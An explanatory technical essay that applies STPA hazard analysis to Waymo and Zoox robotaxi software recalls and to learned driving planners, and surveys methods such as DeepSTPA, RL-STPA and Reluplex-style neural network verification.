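American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the signals are off. In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past them too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles and gives an unusually clear account of how this happened.

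Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software calculated that the car was in the way of one, it could order the car to move on. These courtesy features had been present for some time without causing this behaviour. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, so the courtesy feature made the car drive on.

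The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. An incident in Atlanta on the same date led NHTSA to open an investigation. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes a car that came out of a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then steered right to miss the bus's front corner, turned left across its front and drove down its left side while students were getting off. The two events may be the same, although the car slowed in Waymo's account and stopped in NHTSA's.

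Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the Safety Board decided to conduct a recall. By then Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the behaviour, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

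These errors were rare relative to the distance driven. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's notice, so the 12 citations amount to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Police don't see every illegal pass, so the true rate was surely higher. Even so, a test programme of a few hundred thousand ordinary miles could easily have missed the problem.

An STPA table would record this either as the planner commanding the car to proceed while a school bus has its stop arm out, or as a stop command that ends too soon. The new prediction method was the trigger, but it led to a dangerous command because of the priority given to the courtesy feature. Waymo doesn't say the software was wrong to class the car as being in the way. A car can be in a bus's way and still be required to wait, so the priority is the clearer fault.

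The updated software addresses that fault by no longer giving getting out of another vehicle's way precedence over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo also mentions "other enhancements" around school buses but does not specify them or say whether it changed the prediction method again.

The August change and the older feature could each have looked harmless to the engineers responsible for it. To find the danger in advance, an analyst would have had to identify which existing decisions used the predictions that were about to change, and then realize that those decisions applied at a stopped school bus. Waymo left the form's cause field blank and put the whole explanation in the defect description, so a search of the cause field alone would miss it.

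### Incidents after the update

The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA that five more incidents occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some of the cars involved might not yet have received the fix, because installation took until 17 November. The district documented 19 incidents in all. In one of them, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

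The district asked Waymo to stop operating during student pickup and drop-off times. In an email from NHTSA, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed the software fixes were sufficient.

A year later, in November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

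The NHTSA finding may be less serious than it sounds, because the faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks when Waymo finished installing the fix, and almost a year then passed before the query. Most of the incidents could fall in the longer period even if the weekly rate had dropped substantially. But cars continued to pass school buses after the fix, and NHTSA has yet to determine why. The original fault may not explain all of the later cases. On 12 January 2026, a remote assistant answered "No" to a prompt about whether the bus had active signals, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

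### Closed lanes on the freeway

In July 2026, Waymo reported another problem with priorities. On 11 and 19 April, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo attributes the problem to the software putting too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the work zone, or both.

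This leaves the classification open. The priorities were wrong if the software recognised the work zone but treated something else as more urgent, but if it did not recognise the work zone, the process model was false and the priorities might have been fine. Waymo's remedy covers both possibilities by improving recognition of work zones and giving them a higher priority. It also slows the car when the software detects that the car may be in a work zone, which is useful because it doesn't depend on a certain detection. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

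The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

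Waymo's new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November the company was still working on a final remedy. On the same day, it announced a separate recall because its cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). As in the school bus cases, a stop command ended too soon, but that similarity alone doesn't establish a common cause.

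June's update evidently did not deal with every way a car could end up in a closed lane. The constraint "must not enter a closed lane" is easy to write, but the software has to recognise all the signs, cones, parked vehicles and moving roadblocks that road crews and police use to close lanes.

### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car but did not stop it. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, Texas Public Radio reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

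NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo says that on higher-speed roads, the car may slow but not stop after detecting a lane that may be too flooded to drive through. The cause field is blank again, and this time Waymo does not explain the cause elsewhere in the report. A recent software change is a less likely cause than in the school-bus recall, because the affected software goes back to March 2022, while that recall covered eleven weeks of releases.

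It is fairly clear that the unsafe control action was a speed command that was too high, since the only safe speed at the edge of that water was zero. The software detected the water, so detection can't have been the whole problem. It may have underestimated the depth, which would make the process model false. Or the planner may have weighed the risk from the water against the risk of stopping on a fast road, where a following driver might not react in time. Waymo describes the defect as limited to higher-speed roads, which would fit such a trade-off, but does not mention one. Engineers would need to know which explanation is right before choosing a repair, because a better depth estimate would do little to correct a planner that gave too much weight to the risk of stopping.

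Waymo's interim remedy, which began on the day of the incident, used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This narrowed the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. Waymo could do this within hours, without knowing the cause. But somebody has to anticipate the flood, and nothing in the interim remedy would make the planner stop if a car met unexpected water on a fast road.

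In a letter dated 11 May 2026, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, NHTSA told Waymo that the company had not supplied a remedy and required an amended report. No amended report or final remedy had been found by early December 2026.

### A person the software loses track of

Feedback can also disappear after it has arrived. Zoox reported in May 2025 that one of its vehicles, when stopped or barely moving, might stop detecting a person lying on the ground right beside it and pull away. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), this could happen only in rare circumstances, with the person in certain positions around the vehicle. If the planner's process model no longer contains the person, a command to pull away appears safe.

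Losing track of a person lying there is especially dangerous because the vehicle might have just hit them. Zoox says a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff, but that system would not help someone who had fallen next to the car without being hit.

In other cases the feedback may never reach the planner. Zoox recalled 105 robotaxis in July 2026 because their software might not "detect and respond to" heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The quoted phrase covers two faults. A planner that never receives information about the smoke needs better sensing, while one that receives the information and drives on has the same sort of problem as the Waymo car at the flood.

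### Across the lane line

Another Zoox recall concerns position on the road. On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its driving data and by 5 December had found 62 cases of its vehicles unnecessarily crossing a lane line at or near an intersection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers 332 vehicles and records no collisions.

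Here Zoox filled in the cause field and gave several causes for the one behaviour. Some crossings happened because the software mislabelled double-parked vehicles, which is a false process model. Zoox doesn't specify the error, but the planner presumably steered around these vehicles, or around others it wrongly took to be double-parked. Other crossings followed "unexpected routing changes". A planner that receives a new route halfway through an intersection may have no good path left, so in those cases the problem seems to have started above the planner in the control structure.

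Zoox also blames "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic", but doesn't say what went wrong in them. The planner may have had its priorities wrong, much as Waymo's did with the school buses, and crossed a lane line to keep the intersection clear. It may instead have chosen the right manoeuvre but planned a bad path for it, or the tracking controller may have followed a good path badly.

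Because there were several causes, an update on 7 November dealt with only some of the crossings, and Zoox installed another on 19 December, almost four months after the wide turn. An analyst who had stopped at the first plausible cause would have left the rest in place. The report gives no mileage for the period, so the 62 crossings can't be converted to a rate per mile.

### Commands that the car does not carry out

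None of these recalls clearly involves a correct setpoint that the vehicle failed to reach. The poorly executed manoeuvres at Zoox come closest, if the tracking controller was at fault. Manufacturers do recall ordinary cars for weak brakes and faulty power steering, and a robotaxi built on one can have the same defects. Such defects may be scarce in these reports because the companies were recalling their driving software, not the brakes or steering.

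It can also be hard to tell a bad command from a failure to carry one out. Suppose a planner tells a car travelling at 50 km/h to brake at 7 m/s², which would stop it in about 14 m on a dry road. On the wet road in the Queensland figures, the car can manage only about 4.8 m/s² and needs 20 m, so it stops 6 m beyond the point the planner chose, even though the tracking controller brakes as hard as the tyres allow. An engineer comparing the commanded trajectory with the measured one would see a failure to carry out the command, but the original mistake was the planner's assumption that the road was dry.

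## What changes when the planner is learned

If an engineer had written the planner that braked on a wet road as if it were dry, a colleague could search the code, find the braking deceleration set to a constant 7 m/s² and replace it with a value that depends on the road surface. A learned planner can make the same error without storing the assumption anywhere a person could find it, because its behaviour comes from numerical weights, often millions of them, which training adjusts together. An analyst can still write down the unsafe command, but finding out why the planner sends it is much harder.

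### Where the analysis stalls

The difficulty with a learned planner arises in STPA's fourth step, the search for causes. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal version of this step, with four classes of scenario. In class 1, the controller's input correctly shows the situation, but the controller still sends the unsafe command. In class 2, the input is wrong or missing. In classes 3 and 4, the command is sound, but the system does not carry it out properly. Classes 2 to 4 mostly involve sensors, messages and machinery, which the analyst can investigate in much the same way whether the planner is hand-written or learned.

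For a class 1 scenario, the analyst must ask why the controller would make this decision. Thomas's quick way to answer is to ask engineers who know the system, which took under 15 minutes in one real project. They might explain that the controller uses a default value when a certain signal is missing. The slow way is to check the responsibilities, control algorithm, process model, operating modes and other inputs in a general model of a controller for anything that would explain the command. Both ways assume that somebody knows the rule the controller follows or can look it up. The developers of a neural network know how they trained it, but they usually can't say why it chose 50 km/h rather than 40 on a particular street.

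End-to-end training makes class 1 larger. In a modular car, if the perception software leaves a pedestrian off the list of objects, the planner receives bad input. That is a class 2 scenario, and the analyst then looks for the cause in perception. In an end-to-end system, the input is the camera image. If the pedestrian is visible in it, the input was correct and the error lies entirely inside the network, so the scenario is class 1.

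*SafePlanner* (2026) tested the largely hand-written planner in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 test cases. Using simulator data and the messages that Apollo's modules send each other, the study reduced these to 156 distinct cases and then to 15 categories of root cause. Fixing several of the problems confirmed that it had found the real causes. The same tests on a neural network could have produced the same 520 behaviours, but analysts would have had no planning code in which to look for the causes.

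In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI-Based Systems*, Zimmermann (2022) applied STPA to openpilot, an open-source driving system from comma.ai. The neural network was hard to represent in loss scenarios, especially where its behaviour changes over time without leading directly to a loss.

Some analysts treat the network as a black box and study the system around it. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe preparations for flying the XQ-58A, an uncrewed US military jet, with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents commanded the roll rate, the throttle and how hard the aircraft pulled up. The team assumed that the AI "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards and the test crew could handle it. They found that the limiters, which clipped each command separately, would let through unsafe combinations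 of commands and oscillations that grew over time.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a planned flight test in which a neural network brings one aircraft into formation with another. Most of the paper's requirements apply to the monitoring software, the pilots and the data that the aircraft exchange. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement at Amazon Robotics, with a safety supervisor around the AI. Negri's reason is that classical standards assume designers have fully specified a machine's behaviour in advance.

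Assuming the worst about the network is cautious, and doing so exposed real weaknesses in the XQ-58A's safeguards. But it doesn't show the network's developers what to fix. If a planner orders a dangerous turn once an hour and the fault isn't fixed, the safeguards have to catch one every hour for as long as the system is in use.

### How training leads to a wrong setpoint

To repair the planner, analysts have to look at how the developers made it. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) calls mistakes made during development "latent hazards". A wrong label in the training data is harmless by itself, but it can make the model less accurate and so lead to a hazard on the road. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a guide to using STPA on machine-learning systems, therefore includes datasets, models and the people who work on them in the control structure alongside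 the machinery.

Some of these mistakes come from gaps in the training data. Suppose debris appears in one training image in 10,000. A network that misses all of it is still right about 99.99% of the images, so fixing the error hardly improves its training score. If the network then misses debris on the road, its process model shows an empty lane, and the planner sends a speed setpoint of 110 km/h with a fallen ladder ahead. The data can also omit whole conditions. A planner that imitates drivers recorded only on dry roads would learn to brake too late for wet ones.

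A badly specified reward can produce a wrong setpoint even when the data are complete. For example, a planner might earn 4 points for joining a motorway without slowing down and lose 100 points for a collision. If squeezing into a short gap causes a collision 2% of the time, the expected penalty is 2 points, leaving a net gain of 2. Training therefore favours the short gap, although a developer might well think that a penalty 25 times the bonus puts safety first. Waiting becomes the better choice only if the penalty exceeds 4/0.02 = 200 points, or 4,000 points if the gap causes a collision once in 1,000 merges.

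Analysts can turn hazards into training penalties. Hobbs and colleagues wrote four "soft" constraints for training their network. One is that when the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, the following aircraft's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail. When such a constraint is only a penalty in the reward, the network may learn to break it whenever doing so raises the rest of the reward by more than the penalty.

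A setpoint that was right in training can be wrong in use because the simulation differed from reality. Suppose the brakes in a simulator act instantly, and a planner learns to brake from 50 km/h at 7 m/s² and stop 3 m short of an obstacle. If the real brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 4.2 m before it starts to slow. If the tyres allow no more than 7 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 15 km/h. The XQ-58A's developers had to allow for such differences because they trained the agents in simulation and developed them in a separate programme from the aircraft.

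Retraining can bring back any of these problems after the developers have dealt with them. A reviewer can see what a programmer changed in a piece of code, but retraining can alter every weight in a network, including those behind behaviour the developers did not mean to change. If the old version of a planner fails 200 of 10,000 test encounters and the new one fails 120, the developers may have fixed 100 failures and introduced 20 new ones, which the totals would not reveal. A change to one part can also disrupt another, as in Waymo's school-bus recall (though Waymo did not say whether either part was learned). After retraining, the STPA table of unsafe commands still applies, because it depends on the vehicle and its surroundings, but the analysts' explanations of why the planner sends those commands may no longer be true.

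### DeepSTPA and the emergency brake

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, checked how often analysts had included a system's development in an STPA. Their keyword search found 144 papers, and 31 remained after they removed duplicates, papers that mentioned STPA only in passing, and papers that did not really combine STPA with learning. Only two of the 31 modelled the system's development as well as its operation. Both were about autonomous vehicles and covered security as well as safety. None of the 31 analysed anything smaller than a whole component.

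The figure of two in 31 probably overstates the neglect of the training process. The search also accepted papers on robotics and autonomous systems in general, and the final list includes papers on an automatic crane, a software tool for STPA and human error when ships refuel with liquefied natural gas. Some of these may have had no training process to model. The omission also comes from habit rather than theory, since Leveson's general control structure in *Engineering a Safer World* includes both development and operation.

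The DeepSTPA method adds control loops for each stage of development and divides the network into layers. Its worked example is an automatic emergency brake that uses a deep Q-network, a form of reinforcement learning. The network estimates the total future reward (the Q-value) of each available action, such as braking or not braking, and the system normally takes the action with the highest estimate.

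In the development loops, the developers are the controllers. They write the reward and build simulated scenarios, then train the network, evaluate it and install it in the car. If a fault appears on the road, the analyst can follow the loops back to the stage where it began. The first two unsafe control actions are mistakes by developers:

- UCA-1: an incomplete reward function.
- UCA-2: a wrong hyperparameter, meaning a setting that developers choose before training.

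Qi and colleagues don't name a specific hyperparameter, but the discount factor is a good candidate. It reduces a reward's weight for each step into the future. If the braking system updates its command 20 times a second, a collision two seconds away is 40 steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, the collision penalty keeps 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, of its weight. With a factor of 0.95, it keeps only 13%, and a system trained with that factor might hold its speed until it was too late to stop.

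UCA-3 is that the braking component does not provide the correct signal. Ordinary STPA would find this too, but DeepSTPA goes on to look inside the network:

- UCA-4: a convolutional layer, which slides a small window over its input to pick out features, has too large a window or moves it too far at each step.
- UCA-5: the highest estimated Q-value differs from the true highest Q-value.

UCA-4 makes the network lose detail. In an image 640 pixels wide, moving the window 2 pixels at a time would give about 320 positions across it. Moving it 8 pixels at a time would give about 80, and the network might barely detect a distant pedestrian 6 pixels wide. For UCA-5, suppose the true values are 5 for braking and −40 for not braking. If the network estimates the first correctly but puts the second at 6, the car does not brake, because 6 is higher than 5. The researchers suggest several reasons for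 such an error, including poor performance in situations outside the training data and rewards that come too rarely. Their remedies include more varied training data and extra rewards along the way.

Most of these entries aren't unsafe control actions by the standards of Leveson and Thomas's handbook. "Incomplete reward function design" does not specify a context, and the step size of a convolutional layer is a property of the network rather than a command. More seriously, none of the five began with a braking decision that a trained network got wrong. An analyst could write the same list for many other braking networks before anyone had trained them, so the list is useful as a design checklist but can't explain a particular failure. One of the remedies is to store past experience and train on it repeatedly, but the training stage the researchers describe already includes a store for this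 purpose.

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA, based on a table of their own ratings. They rate DeepSTPA as identifying hazards and causes "comprehensively" and STPA only "partially", but also rate DeepSTPA as more time-consuming and complex. A method that puts more arrows in the diagram will naturally list more unsafe actions. Testing whether the extra ones matter would require giving each method to a separate team, having both teams analyse a network with known faults, and counting how many each team found.

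### End-to-end driving

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu et al., 2025) extends the analysis in the same two directions for end-to-end driving. Its example is a highway pilot system in which developers jointly train the modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. The control structure covers five stages: gathering information about driving scenes, preparing data, training, verification and deployment. Of the 14 representative unsafe control actions the paper presents, 11 occur before the car is on the road.

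These causes are more specific than those in the braking example. The developers leave out scenes in which vehicles weave across each other at motorway ramps, or tunnel entrances where the light changes sharply. They prioritise efficient cruising over safe merging when they optimise the model. The analysis also covers the testers' mistakes, such as an evaluator that scores emergency manoeuvres too generously, or a validator that misses conflicts between trajectories in dense traffic. Including these mistakes makes sense, because a planner's fault reaches the road only if verification misses it.

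One entry shows how the method gets from a symptom to possible repairs. The prediction and planning module misjudges whether other drivers intend to change lanes, so the car might hold 110 km/h as another car moves into the gap ahead. Kou and colleagues give four possible causes:

- The training data contain too few complicated lane changes.
- The model is too simple to pick up the early signs of one.
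- Information passes between modules too slowly, so predictions are out of date.
- The training score gives too little weight to predicting lane changes.

Four different faults could lead to the same wrong setpoint on the road, and each needs a different repair: more recordings, a different network design, faster communication or a new training score.

The analysis can't determine which cause is at work, because Kou and colleagues did not train or test a model. The case study mainly shows that engineers who know the subject can list plausible causes systematically, although the researchers regard it as validating the framework. The method also depends on the modules having recognisable boundaries, and the study is limited to systems that have them. A single network that turns images directly into steering commands would have far fewer.

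To find the cause, developers could add lane-change recordings, retrain the model and see whether its predictions improve, much as the Apollo researchers confirmed their diagnoses by fixing the code.

### RL-STPA and the drone

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, make experiments of this kind part of the hazard analysis. Their method starts with a trained agent and keeps STPA's lists of losses and hazards, but it divides the mission into phases instead of using a control structure. Analysts test the agent in each phase, identify its unsafe actions and disturb the conditions to find out when those actions occur. They use the results to set operating limits or change the training, then repeat the process.

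The example is a simulated quadrotor drone that delivers a package in a forest. It is modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, a very small research drone, and has a laser rangefinder (LiDAR), satellite positioning and motion sensors. It may fly at up to 15 m/s, but must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and deliver the package within 0.5 m of the target. The researchers list three hazards, which are that the drone breaks the separation limit (H-1), fails to reach its destination (H-2), or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre (H-3).

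A single network learned the whole mission over 20 million simulated time steps. The researchers then divided the mission, for testing only, into three phases: take-off and flight to the forest, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Because training isn't divided, the agent can still learn strategies that span several phases. The division makes the analysis manageable, since an analyst doesn't have to consider every possible state of the drone at once.

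They report results only for obstacle avoidance. The drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach a point equally far away on the other side. There are four unsafe actions:

- UCA-1: The agent fails to avoid an obstacle that the drone is approaching [H-1].
- UCA-2: It makes an avoidance manoeuvre when no obstacle is present [H-3].
- UCA-3: It starts the manoeuvre too late [H-1].
- UCA-4: It does not manoeuvre strongly enough to keep a safe distance [H-1].

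The table's entries describe behaviour, such as "avoid obstacle", rather than setpoints. The network sends a stream of control values, and avoidance emerges from that stream. Describing behaviour is a reasonable compromise for a network, since no single value need be unsafe by itself, but an engineer can't use the table to determine which values a safety limit should block.

The researchers flew the drone past one tree at five wind speeds, and past a cluster of three trees in still air. They describe 20 runs for the still-air and 9 m/s cases, and the percentages for the other cases are also consistent with 20 runs.

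| Conditions | Success rate | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% | 20 |
| One tree, 2.25 m/s | 100% | 20 |
| One tree, 4.5 m/s | 95% | 19 |
| One tree, 9 m/s | 55% | 11 |
| One tree, 18 m/s | 40% | 8 |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% | 18 |

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it trained in, with obstacles of constant size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. This is hard to accept, because the drone broke its 0.25 m separation limit in still air with a single tree. The researchers acknowledge this but do not count it as a loss scenario, since the drone reached the other side. But by their own definitions, breaking the limit is a hazard (H-1) even if the drone doesn't crash, and a drone that passes 0.1 m from a tree in still air has little room to drift in a gust.

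The success rate doesn't show this problem because it measures only whether the drone arrived. The researchers devised a score for closeness, −5 × (0.25 − d)/0.25, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. A pass at 0.20 m scores −1 and a pass at 0.05 m scores −4. They don't publish the scores or say how many runs broke the limit. If most of the still-air runs did, then in every condition they tested, the drone did badly at avoiding the hazard they set out to prevent.

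Even judged by success rate, 4.5 m/s is a generous limit. One of the 20 runs at that speed failed, and 20 runs are too few to establish a low failure rate at any speed. The success rate fell by 40 percentage points between 4.5 and 9 m/s, and the researchers tested no speeds in between.

The experiments found a weakness that a test in still air would have missed, but Senczyszyn and colleagues are less successful at explaining it. They attribute the failures with three trees to UCA-4, a manoeuvre that was too weak, which describes what the drone did but not why. They also attribute the failures in the 9 m/s wind to UCA-4, but say that the manoeuvres were sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong. None of the four entries covers a manoeuvre that is too strong when an obstacle is present.

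They argue plausibly that the agent had too little experience of wind in training and that the reward did not penalise close passes enough. They therefore added training stages of 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for breaking the separation limit. They leave the results for a later paper, citing lack of space.

Those results would confirm or refute the diagnosis. If the retrained drone kept its distance in still air and succeeded more often in wind, the proposed causes would look right. Retraining once with only the extra wind and once with only the new penalty would be better still, because changing both together can't show which one helped. The tests should include wind speeds not used in training, such as 7 m/s, in case the agent has adapted only to the speeds it trained on. They would also have to cover all three phases again, because a drone that learns to keep further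 from trees might become worse at landing near them.

Testing phases separately can also miss dangers that begin in an earlier phase. Each avoidance test starts at a fixed distance from the tree, but on a real delivery the drone might arrive faster than expected or already swerving around another tree. The analysts could vary the starting conditions, but this would require more runs. The method already includes seven possible disturbances: sensor noise, blocked vision, delayed sensor data, slow motors, motor noise, wind and fog. Testing six levels of each in every combination would mean about 280,000 conditions, or 5.6 million runs at 20 runs each. The researchers propose concentrating on the more critical regions, and they accept that they may still miss rare cases.

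The wind results also depend on the simulator. A real Crazyflie 2.0 weighs about 27 grams, and 18 m/s is a gale. The simulated drone still got past the tree in eight of 20 runs in that wind, which is surprising and may mean that the simulated wind is gentler than a real one of the same speed. Senczyszyn and colleagues list the gap between simulation and reality among their limitations. They did not fly a physical drone, so the 4.5 m/s limit has been shown only in simulation.

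Replacing the control structure with phases can leave the people and safeguards around the system out of the analysis. Because Bowers and Thomas kept those around the XQ-58A in their diagram, they discovered that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The drone study has no such diagram. One of its constraints requires detecting when the drone comes too close to an obstacle and acting to prevent a collision, but the study does not assign that job to any person or component.

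## How a learned planner is verified before use

Before a computer can check a planner for an unsafe control action, someone has to restate that action as a region of inputs (the context) and a set of outputs that the planner must never give in that region. For the crossing ships, the region could be every encounter in which another vessel is 4 to 5 nautical miles away, approaching from starboard on a collision course at the same speed. If the ship keeps its speed, the forbidden outputs are all heading changes except a starboard turn of at least 29°, the smallest turn that gives a 1-mile miss distance from 4 miles away.

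Developers can then test the planner at chosen points in the region, or try to prove that it behaves correctly throughout. A planner that passes a test at 12 knots could still fail at 12.1 knots, because a neural network's output can change abruptly between similar inputs. A proof covers every point in the region but is much harder to obtain.

### Proving a property of a collision-avoidance network

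The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5° per second), or a strong left or right turn (3° per second). An early version looked up the advisory in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers therefore replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 MB.

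Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but any finite number of tests leaves some possible inputs untested.

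Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to close those gaps by writing ten properties and checking them with a new solver. Their third property concerns an intruder that is close, directly ahead and approaching. The input region is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- intruder within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of dead ahead
- intruder's relative heading at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly head-on
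- own speed at least 980 feet per second, and intruder's speed at least 960

The forbidden output is one in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The solver searches the region for an input that produces this output. If it finds one, engineers can examine that specific failure. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds everywhere in the region.

The search is hard because of the network's rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. In each case the arithmetic is linear and easy to solve. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so a solver that tried every combination of cases would have to check 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

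A network with two ReLUs shows how a solver can avoid most of this work. Suppose the network slows a car that has drifted from the centre of its lane. The input x is the drift in metres, positive to the right. One neuron computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and their sum is the reduction in speed in metres per second. The property to verify is that a drift between 1 m left and 2 m right never slows the car by more than 2 m/s.

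If the solver looks only at each neuron's range, the first can give up to 2 and the second up to 1. The total might then be 3, so the solver can't rule out a violation. It therefore splits the first neuron into its two cases:

1. If x is zero or more, the first neuron gives x and the second gives zero. The total is at most 2.
2. If x is zero or less, the first neuron gives zero and the second gives −x. The total is at most 1.

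Neither case allows a violation, so the property holds. One split was enough for both neurons, because fixing the first also fixed the second.

Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities, by temporarily allowing a mismatch between a ReLU's input and output and then correcting it. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with the same arithmetic as the lane example. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. The solver starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. The first neuron's output must then be 0.5, which does not match its input of zero, so the solver raises that input to 0.5 as well. This makes x equal to 0.5 and the second neuron's input −0.5, which correctly gives an output of zero. All the values are now consistent,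 so the solver has found a suitable input without splitting.

In the ACAS Xu experiments, Reluplex split a neuron only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrowed the possible ranges of other neurons, and splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

Reluplex proved the third property for all 42 networks that the property applies to, taking just under eight hours in total, or about 11 minutes per network. The property does not apply to the other three networks, which cover encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would keep their vertical separation for at least another minute.

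Reluplex proved another property for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. For a different property, it found an input that caused a violation, where the network's output differed from the original table, and the researchers planned to correct this by retraining. A third property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the researchers decided the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. Their decision may well be right, but it is easy to excuse a failure after seeing it, so an assessor would want the reasons in writing.

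### What current tools can verify

Most of the fastest tools now begin with bound propagation. They bound each ReLU's output between two straight lines and carry these bounds through the network to get a range for the final output. If the range includes a forbidden value, they split the input region or a neuron into smaller cases and try again.

An annual competition compares these tools on the same problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a main track with 16 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes one with 24 in the July 2026 round. The winner of that track, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of its 3,373 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in only two months using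 an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu properties, some of which took days to check in 2017, and now limits each to 116 seconds.

The 94% overstates how close the tools are to verifying a planner. Almost a third of the problems come from one set, in which networks with about 4,000 parameters classify sentences. SuperSimple, a basic tool that the organisers included as a baseline, solved 46% of all the problems. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but the people who propose problems often shrink networks to suit the tools. For example, the object detector takes an image only 52 pixels square, and its main component is much smaller than in the original design.

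The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder. The organisers want each tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

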